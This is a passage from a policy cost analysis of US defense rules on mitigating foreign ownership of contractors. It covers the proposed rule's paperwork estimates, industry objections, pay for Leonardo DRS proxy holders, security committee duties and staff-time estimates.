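The three costs total about $8.2 million. The department took the first two from estimates it had already prepared for the form and the system. For the third, it assumed that 7,548 bidders would each make two offers a year and spend ten minutes on each check, at $66.23 an hour including overhead. Those inputs give about $166,600, which differs too little from the department's figure to matter.

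The official total excludes the cost of mitigation itself. The department states that the costs of the "technical requirements related to the FOCI risk mitigation" are "outside of the scope" of the rule. It refers readers to a later section for the explanation, but that section deals with approvals for paperwork. If a company had to appoint an outside director or separate its computer network within 90 days, the total would not include what it spent to do so.

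The department might have left out the cost of mitigation because it was hard to estimate. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) notes that it is not yet clear what mitigation would involve for unclassified contracts. The cost could be small if most companies needed only a board resolution. But even a rough range would have been more informative than no estimate.

The table uses MITRE's hours to roughly check the paperwork figure. It shows what one SF 328 would cost if the company's own staff did all the work at the department's rate of $66.23 an hour, and what it would cost if outside lawyers did half of it. The lawyers' rate of $800 an hour is an assumption.

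| Hours of work | Company staff only | Half by outside lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (lowest answer) | $200 | $1,300 |
| 138 (average) | $9,100 | $59,800 |
| 300 (highest answer) | $19,900 | $129,900 |

For a company with foreign investors, the cost of the form seems to depend mostly on how much of the work lawyers do. The table leaves out DCSA's follow-up questions and later negotiations, so a complicated application could cost considerably more.

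The notice doesn't include the number of companies the $7.35 million covers. Spread over all 37,740, it would be about $195 each, or just under three hours of staff time, which is close to the lowest answer MITRE received. That would be reasonable for a small American machine shop with no foreign ties, but far too low for a company with foreign funds among its investors. If all 37,740 companies needed 138 hours, staff time alone would cost about $345 million. That is surely too high, since most probably have few foreign ties to report, but it shows how much the official figure depends on nearly all of them having simple answers.

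The figure may instead mostly reflect the companies DCSA already reviews. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts these reviews at roughly 2,000 a year. Dividing the figure by 2,000 gives about $3,700, or 56 hours of work, per review, which is more realistic. But then the estimate would leave out most of the companies the new rule would add.

Mitigation could easily cost more than this paperwork. An expert told MITRE that about 3% of cleared companies are under mitigation agreements. At the same rate, about 1,130 of the 37,740 companies would need one. Mitigation would then cost more than the official $8.2 million estimate if it averaged more than about $7,300 per company, or roughly nine hours of a lawyer's time at $800 an hour. The share could be quite different among companies without clearances, but it would have to be very small for mitigation to cost less than the forms.

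### The industry's objection

On July 6, 2026, the last day for comments, CODSIA (2026), a council of eight trade associations for defense and technology companies, asked the department to redo its cost analysis. The department had written that it expected no significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses, because the rule "simply" requires them to disclose information and reduce any risk that applies to them. CODSIA replied that the practical work includes:

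- legal review and tracing the company's owners;
- inquiries to investors and parent companies;
- managing subcontractors and keeping the information current;
- negotiating mitigation measures and putting them in place.

CODSIA also doubted that the check would take only ten minutes. By submitting an offer, a company vouches that its ownership information is current, accurate and complete, and a company with private equity investors or foreign owners may need lawyers to confirm that. Ten minutes seems reasonable if nothing has changed since the last offer, but much too short if the company has just raised money from several new funds.

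CODSIA has the better argument on mitigation. The department can fairly say that most companies will only have to fill in a form, but it cannot judge the effect on those that must do more without counting what they would spend. CODSIA's case is also incomplete, because it gives no dollar amounts. Its members would bear the costs it describes, which include indirect costs from delayed proposals and lost business.

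The two sides also disagree about deadlines. CODSIA considers 90 days unrealistic if a company has to change its investors' rights or negotiate a security control agreement or proxy arrangement. It says the same about the separate deadline of ten business days for starting a plan of action after DCSA notifies a company of a risk. It wants DCSA to set deadlines case by case and to extend them when the government causes the delay.

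A board could pass a simple resolution within 90 days. A proxy agreement would be much harder to finish in that time, given that MITRE's interviewees waited months or years just for DCSA's signature. Unless the department allows lighter or temporary measures for unclassified contracts, a company could miss the deadline while waiting for the agency to approve its plan. It might also have to pay its lawyers more to work quickly.

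CODSIA agrees with the rule's aim of letting the department see who owns companies that do sensitive unclassified work, and it does not ask for the rule to be withdrawn. It recommends running a pilot before the rule takes full effect, publishing targets for DCSA's review times, and allowing contracts to go ahead if DCSA is late and has found no serious risk.

### What the government spends on oversight

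Whether DCSA can keep up depends partly on its budget. Its spending on industrial security fell from $109.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to $102.8 million in 2023, then rose 59% to $163.2 million in 2025, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an April report by GAO, Congress's audit office. DCSA officials attributed the increase partly to new oversight staff and the first development costs of a replacement for NISS.

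The money covers salaries, contractors and computer systems for overseeing all cleared companies, whoever owns them. Spread over more than 12,500 cleared facilities, it comes to about $13,000 per facility. GAO does not report the cost of foreign ownership cases separately. A proportional share for 3% of companies would be about $4.9 million, but these cases probably cost more because they require extra reviews and an agreement that DCSA has to negotiate and monitor.

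Companies do not pay this bill, so it is not a direct cost of mitigation. It is less than an eighth of the $1.41 billion that facilities storing classified material spent on their own security in fiscal year 2017.

Staffing has grown more slowly than the budget. DCSA had 400 people in industrial security in 2021 and 403 in 2024, then added 76 in 2025 to reach 479, or one for about every 26 cleared facilities. Of the new staff, 42 went to headquarters, partly to prepare for the wider vetting of companies Congress had ordered. If all 37,740 companies in the department's estimate were new to the system, there would be about 105 facilities and companies for each employee. Some already have a clearance, and many would need only a quick check, but a company with complicated foreign ownership could wait behind thousands of simple forms while paying lawyers to keep its own form up to date.

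## Paying outside directors and proxy holders

A company that signs a mitigation agreement has to pay the board members who enforce it: outside directors under an SCA or SSA, proxy holders under a proxy agreement, or trustees under a voting trust.

A subsidiary that isn't listed on a stock exchange usually doesn't have to publish what it pays its directors, but a listed company does. Leonardo DRS's *Schedule 14A* (2026), a filing for the company's shareholders, gives each director's pay for 2025. Leonardo DRS is an American defense electronics company with about 7,300 employees. The Italian defense group Leonardo owns 71.3% of it, and the Italian state has about 30% of the votes in Leonardo. The US company therefore operates under a proxy agreement. (Filings of this kind are called proxy statements because they ask shareholders how to vote. The name has nothing to do with foreign ownership.)

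### Who can serve

Proxy holders and trustees have to meet the same conditions as outside directors. Besides citizenship, residence and a clearance, the Defense Security Service's *Qualifications for Outside Directors/Proxy Holders/Trustees* requires all of them to be "completely disinterested".

Disinterest is probably the hardest condition to meet. In an older sample letter to nominees, DCSA (then called the Defense Security Service) defined it as having no prior contractual, financial or employment relationship with the company, its ultimate parent or any affiliate, and applied the same test to the nominee's immediate family. A retired engineer who once consulted for the parent would fail, and so might a retired general whose daughter works for one of its subsidiaries. If the parent is a large defense group with many subsidiaries, the test could rule out many of the people who know the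 industry best.

The company proposes a nominee, and the agency sends that person a questionnaire. It asks:

- who nominated them, and whether they have any connection with the company or its owner;
- whether they sit on other boards with the company's managers or directors;
- whether they or their family owe money to any of these people;
- what pay the company has offered, and whether they will receive money for any other services;
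- how they plan to oversee the company if they live in another state.

The nominee signs the answers in front of a witness, and the appointment takes effect only when the agency approves it. Some of the questions cover pay, so officials can object to a suspicious pay arrangement before it begins.

According to Crowell & Moring's *DSS Initiative to Adopt a More Holistic Evaluation of FOCI Boards* (2018), the agency planned to judge each nominee as part of the whole board, so that business experience could count as well as a national security background. It also hinted that it might relax the ban on prior relationships. Leonardo DRS's current proxy agreement, included in its *Form 8-K* (2025), makes one exception to that ban. Someone who has already been a proxy holder or outside director at the company, or at a cleared affiliate, can still qualify with advance written approval. This lets a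 foreign group reuse experienced people across its US subsidiaries.

The five current proxy holders at Leonardo DRS have all held senior government posts. Frances Townsend was President George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, George Casey was the Army's chief of staff, and Kenneth Krieg ran acquisition at the Department of Defense. Louis Brothers and Reuben Jeffery were under secretaries. Three of the five also sit on the boards of other listed companies, so Leonardo DRS probably has to offer them about as much pay as those companies do.

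### What they do in a year

The Defense Security Service's *Guidelines for Trustees, Proxy Holders, and Outside Directors* date from 2009 but describe the job in fair detail. The agency first briefs the new director, who then signs the mitigation agreement. The guidelines recommend that at least one outside director attend the agency's first inspection, walk around the site and talk to the security staff.

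After that, most of the scheduled work is quarterly. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* includes quarterly meetings of the board and of the government security committee. Under the 2009 guidelines, outside directors were also expected to meet the shareholders one to four times a year, in addition to the committee's annual report and meeting with the agency. The agency invited all outside directors to a conference each autumn.

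The work between meetings is harder to measure. One of the directors has to approve most visits between the company's staff and its foreign affiliates. The directors also check that the company follows its plans for protecting technology and communications. In 2009, this included reviewing phone logs and emails. They have to make sure that the owner provides only approved services. Under an SSA, at least one outside director also sits on the committee that reviews senior managers' pay, which makes it harder for the owner to reward a manager who puts its wishes ahead of security.

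The Defense Security Service warned nominees to expect "a significant time commitment and constant supervision" of the company. It strongly discouraged them from sitting on more than three such boards, though no rule prevented it. Under an SCA, board and committee meetings were valid only if at least one outside director attended. If a company had only one outside director, that director's illness could stop the board from making decisions.

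Proxy holders have more to do than outside directors because they take over most of the owner's role. At Leonardo DRS, they must meet at least four times a year, write their own operating procedures, and approve commercial deals with Leonardo's other companies in advance. But each one promises to attend only half of the meetings the group formally calls, and can miss more with a good reason.

In practice they attend more than that. Leonardo DRS reports that every director attended at least 75% of their board and committee meetings in 2025. The board met seven times, the audit committee seven, the compensation committee six, and the nominating and government security committees four times each. If committee seats were the same in 2025 as in early 2026, each proxy holder had between 17 and 22 meetings to attend, and the three other paid directors had 13, 14 and 18.

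By this count, the security committee added only four meetings a year to an ordinary director's work. The count leaves out visit requests, the annual review with DCSA and separate meetings of the proxy holders, so the real difference is larger. It could be much larger at a company whose owner visits often.

### Why the owner must not control their pay

Suppose an outside director refuses to let the parent's engineers visit a laboratory. If the parent could respond by halving the director's fee, every refusal would put the director's income at risk. Most directors might still refuse, but the government would have to rely on their willingness to lose money.

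DCSA's proxy template reduces this risk by fixing the proxy holders' pay. They negotiate it with the foreign owner, the company pays it, and DCSA receives a copy of the terms. Nobody can then change the terms while the proxy holders are in office. The rule covers raises as well as cuts, which makes sense because an owner could use a raise to reward cooperation.

Other parts of the template support this rule. The owner cannot dismiss a proxy holder over an ordinary disagreement, and the proxy holder cannot take a consulting contract from the owner or have any other unapproved relationship with it. Without that ban, the owner could leave the official fee unchanged and pay the proxy holder separately for favors.

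As prices rise, a completely fixed fee loses more purchasing power the longer someone serves. Townsend and Krieg have been directors of Leonardo DRS since 2009. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a fee fixed for 16 years loses about a third of its value. The company would eventually have to replace experienced proxy holders or pay newcomers more than the people who train them.

An earlier version of Leonardo DRS's agreement, the *Amended and Restated Proxy Agreement*, had the same rule as the template. The version that took effect in March 2025 is more flexible. It lets Leonardo DRS increase the pay of a proxy holder or other director during their tenure "in accordance with normal practices for U.S. public companies", but not reduce it. The owner still has to approve the terms.

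The new clause gives the owner slightly more influence than a fixed fee would. The owner cannot punish a proxy holder by cutting their pay, but might be able to refuse a raise. The reference to normal practices should prevent unusually generous increases, and it would be difficult to single anyone out because the company uses one pay scale for all its non-employee directors. The clause seems a reasonable compromise for a listed company that reviews directors' pay regularly.

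It isn't entirely clear whether the clause protects each part of a director's pay or only the total. In January 2025, two months before the clause took effect, Leonardo DRS raised the basic cash fee and the stock award by $10,000 each, but cut the extra fee for chairing a committee from $40,000 to $20,000. Pay for most committee chairs therefore stayed at $290,000, while pay for directors who didn't chair a committee rose from $250,000 to $270,000. If the company made the same change now, a chair could argue that it had reduced one of the terms, even though the total was the same.

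The owner may have more influence when a term ends. Under DCSA's template, the remaining proxy holders choose a successor and the owner has only a limited veto. But at Leonardo DRS, the Italian group's US holding company appoints successors, subject to DCSA's approval. It can also reappoint a sitting proxy holder without that approval if there has been no break in service. A term normally lasts three years and pays about $810,000 at the basic rate. A proxy holder who wants to be reappointed therefore has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the owner, even though nobody can cut their current pay.

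Proxy holders still have reasons to resist pressure from the owner. They have other income, reputations to protect, and a duty to report to DCSA any attempt by the owner to exert improper influence. But one long, nonrenewable term, or a rule barring the owner from choosing their successors, would protect their independence better than the ban on pay cuts alone.

### Protection against legal claims

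An owner that cannot cut a director's pay might still threaten to sue, perhaps claiming that an unnecessary refusal cost it a valuable contract. The legal protection in the agreement therefore also helps keep the director independent.

Under DCSA's template, the company and the foreign owner are "jointly and severally" responsible for covering claims against a proxy holder, so the proxy holder can demand the full amount from either. They must also advance legal defense costs rather than wait until the case ends. Insurance for these costs is optional.

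Under the older agreement at Leonardo DRS, the company and Leonardo's US holding company each paid half of any advance payments. A proxy holder had to repay the money if a court reached a final judgment of gross negligence or willful misconduct. Under the current agreement, the protection follows the company's certificate of incorporation and covers reasonable legal defense costs.

Insuring outside directors and proxy holders probably adds little cost for a listed company, which would normally insure its directors anyway. A private subsidiary might have to buy a new policy, especially if its board previously consisted only of the parent's executives, who were covered by the group's insurance. An uninsured subsidiary might pay nothing for years and then face a large legal bill.

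### What Leonardo DRS pays

In 2025 each non-employee director of Leonardo DRS received a cash fee of $110,000 and a stock award worth about $160,000. The award consists of restricted stock units, which turn into shares after a year if the director is still on the board. Chairing a committee added $20,000 in cash, and the lead director received another $40,000. The company paid no fees for individual meetings but reimbursed travel and other reasonable expenses.

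The company's April 2026 filing lists five of its nine directors as proxy holders: Townsend, Brothers, Casey, Jeffery and Krieg. Jeffery joined on April 1, 2026, so he received no pay in 2025. The fifth proxy holder in 2025 was almost certainly David Carey, who retired on March 31, 2026. He sat on the government security committee, which is open only to proxy holders and the chief executive.

| Director | Proxy holder in 2025 | Cash | Stock | Total |
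|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Townsend | Yes | $170,000 | $159,984 | $329,984 |
| David Carey | Yes (inferred) | $130,000 | $159,984 | $289,984 |
| Kenneth Krieg | Yes | $130,000 | $159,984 | $289,984 |
| Louis Brothers | Yes | $110,000 | $159,984 | $269,984 |
| George Casey | Yes | $110,000 | $159,984 | $269,984 |
| Mary Gallagher | No | $130,000 | $159,984 | $289,984 |
| Gail Baker | No | $110,000 | $159,984 | $269,984 |
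| Eric Salzman | No | $110,000 | $159,984 | $269,984 |

Leonardo DRS's five proxy holders together received $1,449,920, of which $650,000 was cash and $799,920 was stock. This gross cost excludes travel and insurance. The company reported $4.2 billion in new orders, or 1.2 times its revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $3.5 billion. The proxy holders' pay was about 0.04% of that revenue.

The proxy holders received no premium for their security duties. Brothers, a proxy holder, earned the same as Baker and Salzman, who were not. Townsend earned more for being lead director and chairing the compensation committee. Carey's extra $20,000 was probably for chairing the government security committee, since other directors chaired the company's three remaining committees.

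More than half of the proxy holders' pay is in company stock, and the company expects each of them to build up shares worth five times the annual cash fee, or $550,000. This could discourage them from approving security measures that reduce profits, since they would lose money too. But the stock also gives them a reason to be strict, because losing the company's clearance would hurt the share price far more than most security measures would. A private subsidiary would probably pay only cash, because shares in the foreign parent would give the subsidiary's directors a financial interest in the company whose influence they are supposed to limit.

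The cost is higher in 2026. Townsend became chair of the board in January, and the company replaced the $40,000 fee for the lead director with a $140,000 stock award for the chair. At the new rates, five proxy holders would cost about $1.55 million for a full year.

### How much of the pay is extra

The proxy agreement's incremental cost depends on who would have sat on the board without it. The fairest comparison is to the same company, still majority-owned by Leonardo but without the agreement, because this separates the cost of the agreement from the cost of having an Italian shareholder.

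Leonardo DRS trades on Nasdaq, which normally requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent. Nasdaq exempts companies in which one shareholder has most of the votes, as is the case at Leonardo DRS, but they still need at least three independent directors for their audit committees. Leonardo DRS's three paid directors who aren't proxy holders could fill those seats.

The table compares the proxy holders' actual pay in 2025 with what the company would have paid under three possible boards. Each of the three has nine members, including the chief executive, and the US company pays no fee to any representatives of Leonardo.

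| Board without the agreement | Extra cost of the five proxy holders |
|---|---|
| Eight independent directors | $20,000 to $60,000 |
| Five independent directors and three Leonardo representatives | $830,000 to $870,000 |
| Three independent directors and five Leonardo representatives | Up to $1.45 million |

With eight independent directors, the company would pay nearly as much as it does now. The only clear extra cost is the $20,000 for chairing the government security committee. The higher figure also includes the lead director's $40,000. The proxy agreement required a lead director in 2025 because the chair was the chief executive, not a proxy holder, but many listed companies have a lead director in that situation.

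The second board has nine members and the smallest possible independent majority. Two of the five proxy holders would take the place of independent directors paid the same amount, so only the other three add to the cost. On the third board, none of the five would replace a paid director, so the extra cost could be close to the whole $1.45 million, or slightly less if another director received some of the committee fees.

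Leonardo DRS says that it has chosen to have a majority of independent directors even though Nasdaq doesn't require one. This choice is only weak evidence for the lowest estimate, because the proxy agreement already fills five of the nine seats with people who have no ties to the owner. Without the agreement, an owner with 71.3% of the shares would presumably want several seats for its own executives. An incremental cost of between $0.8 million and $1.4 million therefore seems more likely than one near zero.

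By contrast, a company that already had a mostly independent board and no majority owner might spend almost nothing extra on fees if DCSA accepted newcomers in place of some existing directors at the same pay. It would still have to find people who meet the conditions, and it might lose directors it wanted to keep.

### How far the figures apply to other companies

A typical foreign-owned contractor has fewer of these directors than Leonardo DRS, whose agreement requires at least five proxy holders. A Department of Defense rule published in 2014 gave averages of two outside directors per SCA, three per SSA, and three proxy holders per proxy agreement. An SCA can require only one outside director, but some companies may have appointed a second so the board could still meet if one was absent.

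For 2011, the department counted five companies under SCAs, 16 under SSAs, nine under proxy agreements and none under voting trusts. At the average numbers per company, that makes 85 positions. The 30 companies were about 0.3% of the more than 10,000 contractors the department oversaw, far below the 3% that an expert gave MITRE in 2025. The department may have counted only new agreements, since it was calculating the cost of vetting new directors. The averages are still useful, but the totals aren't a reliable measure of the whole group in 2011.

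The vetting cost the government $181,791. A background investigation cost $228 for a Secret clearance and $4,005 for Top Secret, so nearly all of the money went to the 43 positions that needed Top Secret access. Two of the multiplications printed in the rule contain mistakes, though their results and the total are correct. One uses the Top Secret price for 12 companies that needed only Secret clearances, and the other uses three directors instead of two for a pair of SCAs.

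The next table applies Leonardo DRS's 2025 rates to the department's averages. It shows the cost of paying only the basic cash fee of $110,000 and of paying the full $270,000, which includes the value of the stock. No company is known to have paid these totals.

| Agreement | Average number of directors or proxy holders | Cash fee only | Full basic pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | 2 | $220,000 | $540,000 |
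| SSA | 3 | $330,000 | $810,000 |
| Proxy agreement | 3 | $330,000 | $810,000 |

The cash-only figures are probably the better guide for a private subsidiary. Leonardo DRS sets its directors' pay with a consultant, who compares it with pay at similar listed companies. A private subsidiary has no public shareholders, and its directors may not have to deal with securities filings or sit on as many committees. The cash-only figures aren't a minimum, since a small subsidiary with a single classified contract might find qualified people for much less than $110,000.

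A private company might also have to pay more than its size suggests. Three people have to share work that five share at Leonardo DRS, and an outside director under an SSA has to deal with the owner's representatives at every board meeting. Candidates may also be considering offers from larger companies. Krieg, for example, serves on the boards of two listed companies, as well as on several private boards and boards set up to mitigate foreign ownership.

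Directors' fees also take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A subsidiary with $50 million in revenue that paid three outside directors $110,000 each would spend about 0.7% of its revenue on them, roughly 16 times the share that Leonardo DRS spends on its five proxy holders.

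## The government security committee and compliance staff

Outside directors and proxy holders do much of their security work through the government security committee. Their fees already cover that time, so the committee's added cost is mostly the time employees spend attending its meetings, preparing its papers and carrying out its decisions.

### Who sits on the committee

Unless DCSA agrees otherwise, the rule in the eCFR limits the government security committee to outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and cleared company officers who are also directors. A director who represents the foreign owner cannot join. In DCSA's standard arrangement, the facility security officer and the technology control officer advise the committee but are not members.

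In its 2026 filing, Leonardo DRS lists nine members of its government security committee: the five proxy holders, the chief executive, the general counsel, the facility security officer and the technology control officer. George Casey, a proxy holder, chairs the committee. The company's three other independent directors are not members.

Leonardo DRS's *Charter of the Government Security Committee* (2023) allows only the proxy holders to vote, though the executives can argue their case. Three of the five proxy holders make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so two could in theory settle a question. The charter requires at least four meetings a year, and the committee held four in 2025.

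The government security committee handles many subjects that would also suit an ordinary risk committee, including cyber threats, spying, physical threats to staff and buildings, and compliance with export laws. But a board can usually reorganize or dissolve its risk committee, while a company under one of these agreements has to keep its security committee for as long as the agreement lasts.

The members also answer to the government personally. Under an earlier version of Leonardo DRS's proxy agreement, available on the contract database Law Insider, each member signs a certificate acknowledging that the government relies on them, first on joining the committee and again at every annual meeting with DCSA. Members must make their best efforts to ensure that DCSA learns of any known violation, and the committee's secretary keeps the minutes for DCSA to review.

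The security committee also makes more detailed decisions than a risk committee, which would typically approve a policy on dealings with the parent company and leave managers to apply it. The security committee may have to approve a particular service or meeting in advance.

Management cannot fully control these costs, because the charter lets the committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers and set their pay, and the company has to provide the money.

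### The work of a year

The quarterly meetings take up directors' and employees' time. At Leonardo DRS, nine members attending four meetings a year makes 36 attendances, 16 of them by employees. Preparation probably takes longer than the meetings, because security staff must gather reports from around the company and the secretary must keep accurate records.

Training takes a little time from many more people. Every cleared company, whoever owns it, has to give its cleared employees security training at least once a year. At Leonardo DRS, the committee also oversees training on the proxy agreement. The security officer or technology control officer would normally prepare this training. The earlier agreement also allowed notices in bulletins and newsletters, which would take much less of employees' time.

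Committee members need training too. The Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) described plans to require new outside directors and proxy holders to finish basic courses within 45 days of approval. They would then repeat the main course every five years and an insider threat course every two years. ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work* recommends that independent lawyers train the whole board, including the owner's representatives, which would add legal fees.

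Contractors have to approve visits and record contacts with the owner all year. Koleff (2025), in *FOCI*, describes the procedure from the perspective of the security director at Sparton DeLeon Springs, a contractor under a proxy agreement. An employee who wants to meet someone from a foreign affiliate, even at a trade show, has to ask seven days in advance and explain why a call would not be enough. The security officer, the technology control officer and committee members have to approve the request.

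The company then checks the visitor against lists of barred parties, issues a badge and provides an escort. Visitors from affiliates get a foreign visitor's badge even if they are US citizens. Afterwards, someone writes a report on the meeting. Phone calls with affiliates also require a request. DCSA lets each committee decide how much notice to require, so other companies may ask for less than seven days.

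Koleff also describes a way to avoid some of these requests. In the group he describes, a US parent with its own SSA stands between the foreign owner and the proxy companies. The US parent's employees can visit a proxy company after coordinating with their counterparts there and filling in a notification form. But the parent and the proxy company have to record the services they provide to each other. Each department reports on these services monthly, coordinators meet about them every month, and both companies' security committees get a quarterly report.

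The committee's chair sends DCSA an annual compliance report. Under Leonardo DRS's earlier agreement, the company's president submits it jointly with the chair. The report has to describe how the company has carried out the agreement, any violations (including accidental ones) and any changes to security procedures, senior managers or ownership. It also has to confirm that someone has reviewed the records of visits and communications with the owner's group, and list transfers of classified or controlled information to that group in date order. The list is easy to write if employees recorded each transfer at the time, but could take weeks otherwise.

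The security officer probably drafts most of the report, with help from the technology control officer and the lawyers. In 2018, the Defense Security Service also expected each outside director and proxy holder to explain what they had done about security threats during the year.

DCSA then meets with the committee to discuss whether the agreement is working and whether any procedures should change. Leonardo DRS's earlier agreement also required the chief financial officer and representatives of the owner to attend. Under that requirement, with today's committee, ten people from the company would attend, five of them employees.

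### What the committee cannot decide alone

DCSA leaves some matters to the committee or its members. Under Leonardo DRS's earlier agreement, a majority of the proxy holders could approve a joint commercial project with one of the owner's companies. The company then had to tell DCSA about it by a deadline that depended on the risk.

The rules are stricter for services between the company and its affiliates. According to DCSA, both the committee and the agency must approve these in advance. For example, both would have to approve a parent's offer to run its subsidiary's payroll. DCSA also has to approve the plans that separate the company from its owner, and does not consider the mitigation final until it has approved all those it requires.

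MITRE's interviews showed that companies complain about how long DCSA takes over even minor matters. In a 2025 filing, Leonardo DRS said it had been working under an interim version of its current agreement, based on a February 2021 letter, while it waited for the Department of Defense to approve the final one. The final agreement took effect in March 2025, about four years after the letter. The company could keep its clearances in the meantime, so the wait probably did less harm than it would have done to a company seeking its first clearance.

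DCSA has already vetted the people who vote on the committee, but they have divided duties, which is the best reason for DCSA to approve even routine services itself. The Defense Security Service wrote that these boards must "serve multiple masters", because they have to protect the shareholders' interests as well as the government's. A shared service often saves money, so even a conscientious committee might underestimate its security risk. DCSA can also compare the proposal with similar arrangements at other companies.

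That reasoning is convincing for a shared computer network, but much less so for a small change to a payroll service that DCSA has already approved. DCSA could let committees approve low-risk changes themselves and report them afterwards, as Leonardo DRS's proxy holders could with commercial projects. This would save companies some staff time and a lot of waiting, though DCSA would have to define "low-risk" carefully.

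### Which posts the agreement adds

The facility security officer's ordinary work is not a cost of mitigation. That work includes reporting the events listed in eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, such as suspicious contacts, lost classified information and changes of ownership.

The agreement expands the officer's job. The officer becomes the committee's principal adviser, must attend its meetings, and checks every day that the company follows its plans. According to ISI, the senior manager supervises the officer's daily work, but the officer carries out security functions under the committee's authority. Management cannot appoint or replace the officer unless the committee's chair agrees.

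A company may be able to cover the extra work without hiring anyone. At Sparton, Koleff is the director of security, the facility security officer, the proxy security officer and the committee's principal adviser. One person might not have enough time for all four roles at a company that is in frequent contact with its owner.

The technology control officer is the clearest addition. The Department of Defense expects the committee to ensure the company appoints one. At Leonardo DRS, this officer advises the committee on protecting controlled information that is not classified, and runs the company's export compliance procedures and training. A missile manufacturer probably already has an export compliance manager who could take on the role, but a software company that exports nothing sensitive might have to hire someone.

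The regulation doesn't create a separate post for logging visits, calls and emails. A small company can give this work to the security officer or an assistant, while a large one may need several people.

Some agreements require still more records. Holland & Knight (2022) reported that more than 600 facilities were under some form of mitigation and that DCSA was adding company-specific provisions to its standard agreements. One such provision requires the company to tell its government customer if it uses foreign technology on a classified contract. Leonardo DRS's earlier agreement had a similar rule for technology from the owner's group. Managers had to notify the customer after winning the contract, unless the customer had declined such notices in writing, and give the committee a yearly report on all these notices.

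### Estimating the cost of staff time

Companies rarely publish how much time this work takes, so the hours in the next table are assumptions. The hourly rate of $66.23 comes from the Department of Defense's 2026 proposed rule and includes overhead. At 2,080 paid hours a year, one full-time post costs about $138,000.

The small subsidiary in the table has 100 employees at one site and receives 100 visit requests a year. The large company has 7,000 employees at many sites and receives 1,500 requests. The estimate also assumes that:

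- each visit request takes two hours of staff time, including the report afterwards;
- every employee spends half an hour a year on training about the agreement, and preparing it takes 30 hours at the small company and 200 at the large one;
- the technology control officer's other duties take 400 hours a year at the small company and two full-time posts at the large one;
- executives' time costs $200 an hour.

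The table counts only the extra hours that the agreement causes. It leaves out the directors' time, which their fees already cover.

| Work | Small subsidiary: hours | Small subsidiary: cost | Large company: hours | Large company: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and attending committee meetings | 120 | $7,900 | 400 | $26,500 |
| Handling visit requests | 200 | $13,200 | 3,000 | $198,700 |
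| Logging contacts and checking emails | 200 | $13,200 | 4,160 | $275,500 |
| Training about the agreement | 80 | $5,300 | 3,700 | $245,100 |
| Annual report and meeting with DCSA | 120 | $7,900 | 500 | $33,100 |
| Technology control officer's other duties | 400 | $26,500 | 4,160 | $275,500 |
| Executives' time | 56 | $11,200 | 88 | $17,600 |
| **Total** | **1,176** | **about $85,000** | **16,008** | **about $1.07 million** |

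Excluding the executives, the work takes roughly half a post at the small subsidiary and between seven and eight posts at the large company. For a small subsidiary with $50 million in revenue, $85,000 is about 0.17% of revenue and about a quarter of the $330,000 that three outside directors would cost at Leonardo DRS's basic cash fee. Leonardo DRS is about the size of the large company, and $1.07 million would be about 0.03% of its revenue.

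The hourly rate for staff may be too low, since the department used it for staff who check forms. Experienced security managers with Top Secret clearances probably cost more. If the staff rate were 50% higher, the totals would be about $122,000 and $1.6 million. The executives' rate affects the totals much less because they spend few hours on this work.

The small subsidiary's total cost depends mostly on how it fills the technology control officer role. If an export compliance manager can take on the duties without extra hours, the total falls to about $59,000. If the company can't find anyone to do the job part-time and has to hire a full-time officer, the total rises to about $197,000.

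Training is one of the easiest places for the large company to save money. It could save up to $230,000 a year by sending employees a short notice instead of holding a half-hour session. Reducing visits would also save money, but might make it harder to work with the owner's other companies.

The estimate excludes the cost of outside lawyers, computer systems and audits. Leonardo DRS's earlier agreement, for example, required an independent auditor to check its compliance with export laws every other year. A company that already pays for such audits could continue them at little extra cost, but other companies would have a new expense.

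## Technology control plans and separation from the foreign owner

The security committee and its staff spend much of their time enforcing written plans that separate the company from its foreign owner. The rule in the eCFR describes four plans, for technology, electronic communications, services shared with affiliates, and the location of offices. Companies also need procedures for visits. The plans supplement the mitigation agreement, so a company and DCSA can change one plan without renegotiating everything else.

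Writing a plan requires staff time and legal fees, mostly at the start. Following it may also require a separate email system, an extra accountant or a different building, and the company may have to pay for these as long as the agreement lasts.

### The technology control plan

An SCA and all stricter agreements require a technology control plan, which keeps controlled information from unauthorized foreign employees, visitors and affiliates. DCSA treats the plan as specific to each facility, so a company that does sensitive work at several sites may have to write several versions.

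Under the Defense Security Service's *Sample Technology Control Plan (TCP)*, the company lists the controlled information that foreign nationals may see and gets State Department approval before releasing any of it. Foreign employees and visitors attend a briefing and sign a non-disclosure statement. Employees who deal with them get their own briefing and a copy of the plan. If necessary, the company issues special badges, provides escorts and sets up a separate work area.

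Only the separate work area is likely to need construction. A company with a few foreign visitors a month could manage with badges and escorts, but one whose foreign engineers work next to a controlled project might need a locked room or floor.

Foreign ownership adds only part of this cost, because under US export law a company with foreign employees would need most of the same briefings and barriers even if its owner were American. The agreement adds DCSA's approval, the committee's oversight and the controls on the owner's staff.

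MITRE's interviewees complained that the sample plan dates from 2012 and comes with no guidance. A company therefore has to work out how the plan applies to newer technology, such as shared cloud storage, or pay someone else to do it.

### Email and networks

The electronic communications plan covers email, telephone calls, video meetings and faxes between the company and its affiliates. It is meant to prevent unauthorized disclosures and stop the owner from using these channels to influence classified work. The company must submit the plan within 45 days of signing the agreement, and DCSA warns that missing the deadline may harm the company's clearance. A company that still uses its parent's network when it signs would have little time to design a new one, so it should probably start during the negotiations.

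The rule in the eCFR calls for "clear technical and logical separation" of networks. Logical separation means that software settings keep two groups of users apart even if they share some equipment. The rule allows some sharing, and the company draws a diagram showing which networks it will share with its affiliates and which it will close to them. It also describes its firewalls, monitoring, maintenance and remote administration, and separate email servers where appropriate. Remote administration is a particular concern because a technician at the parent who can reset passwords may be able to open any mailbox.

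By 2020 DCSA required a technology control plan under SCAs as well as under the three stricter agreements. A company negotiating an SCA should therefore budget for one, even though the Department of Defense's 2014 manual doesn't list the requirement.

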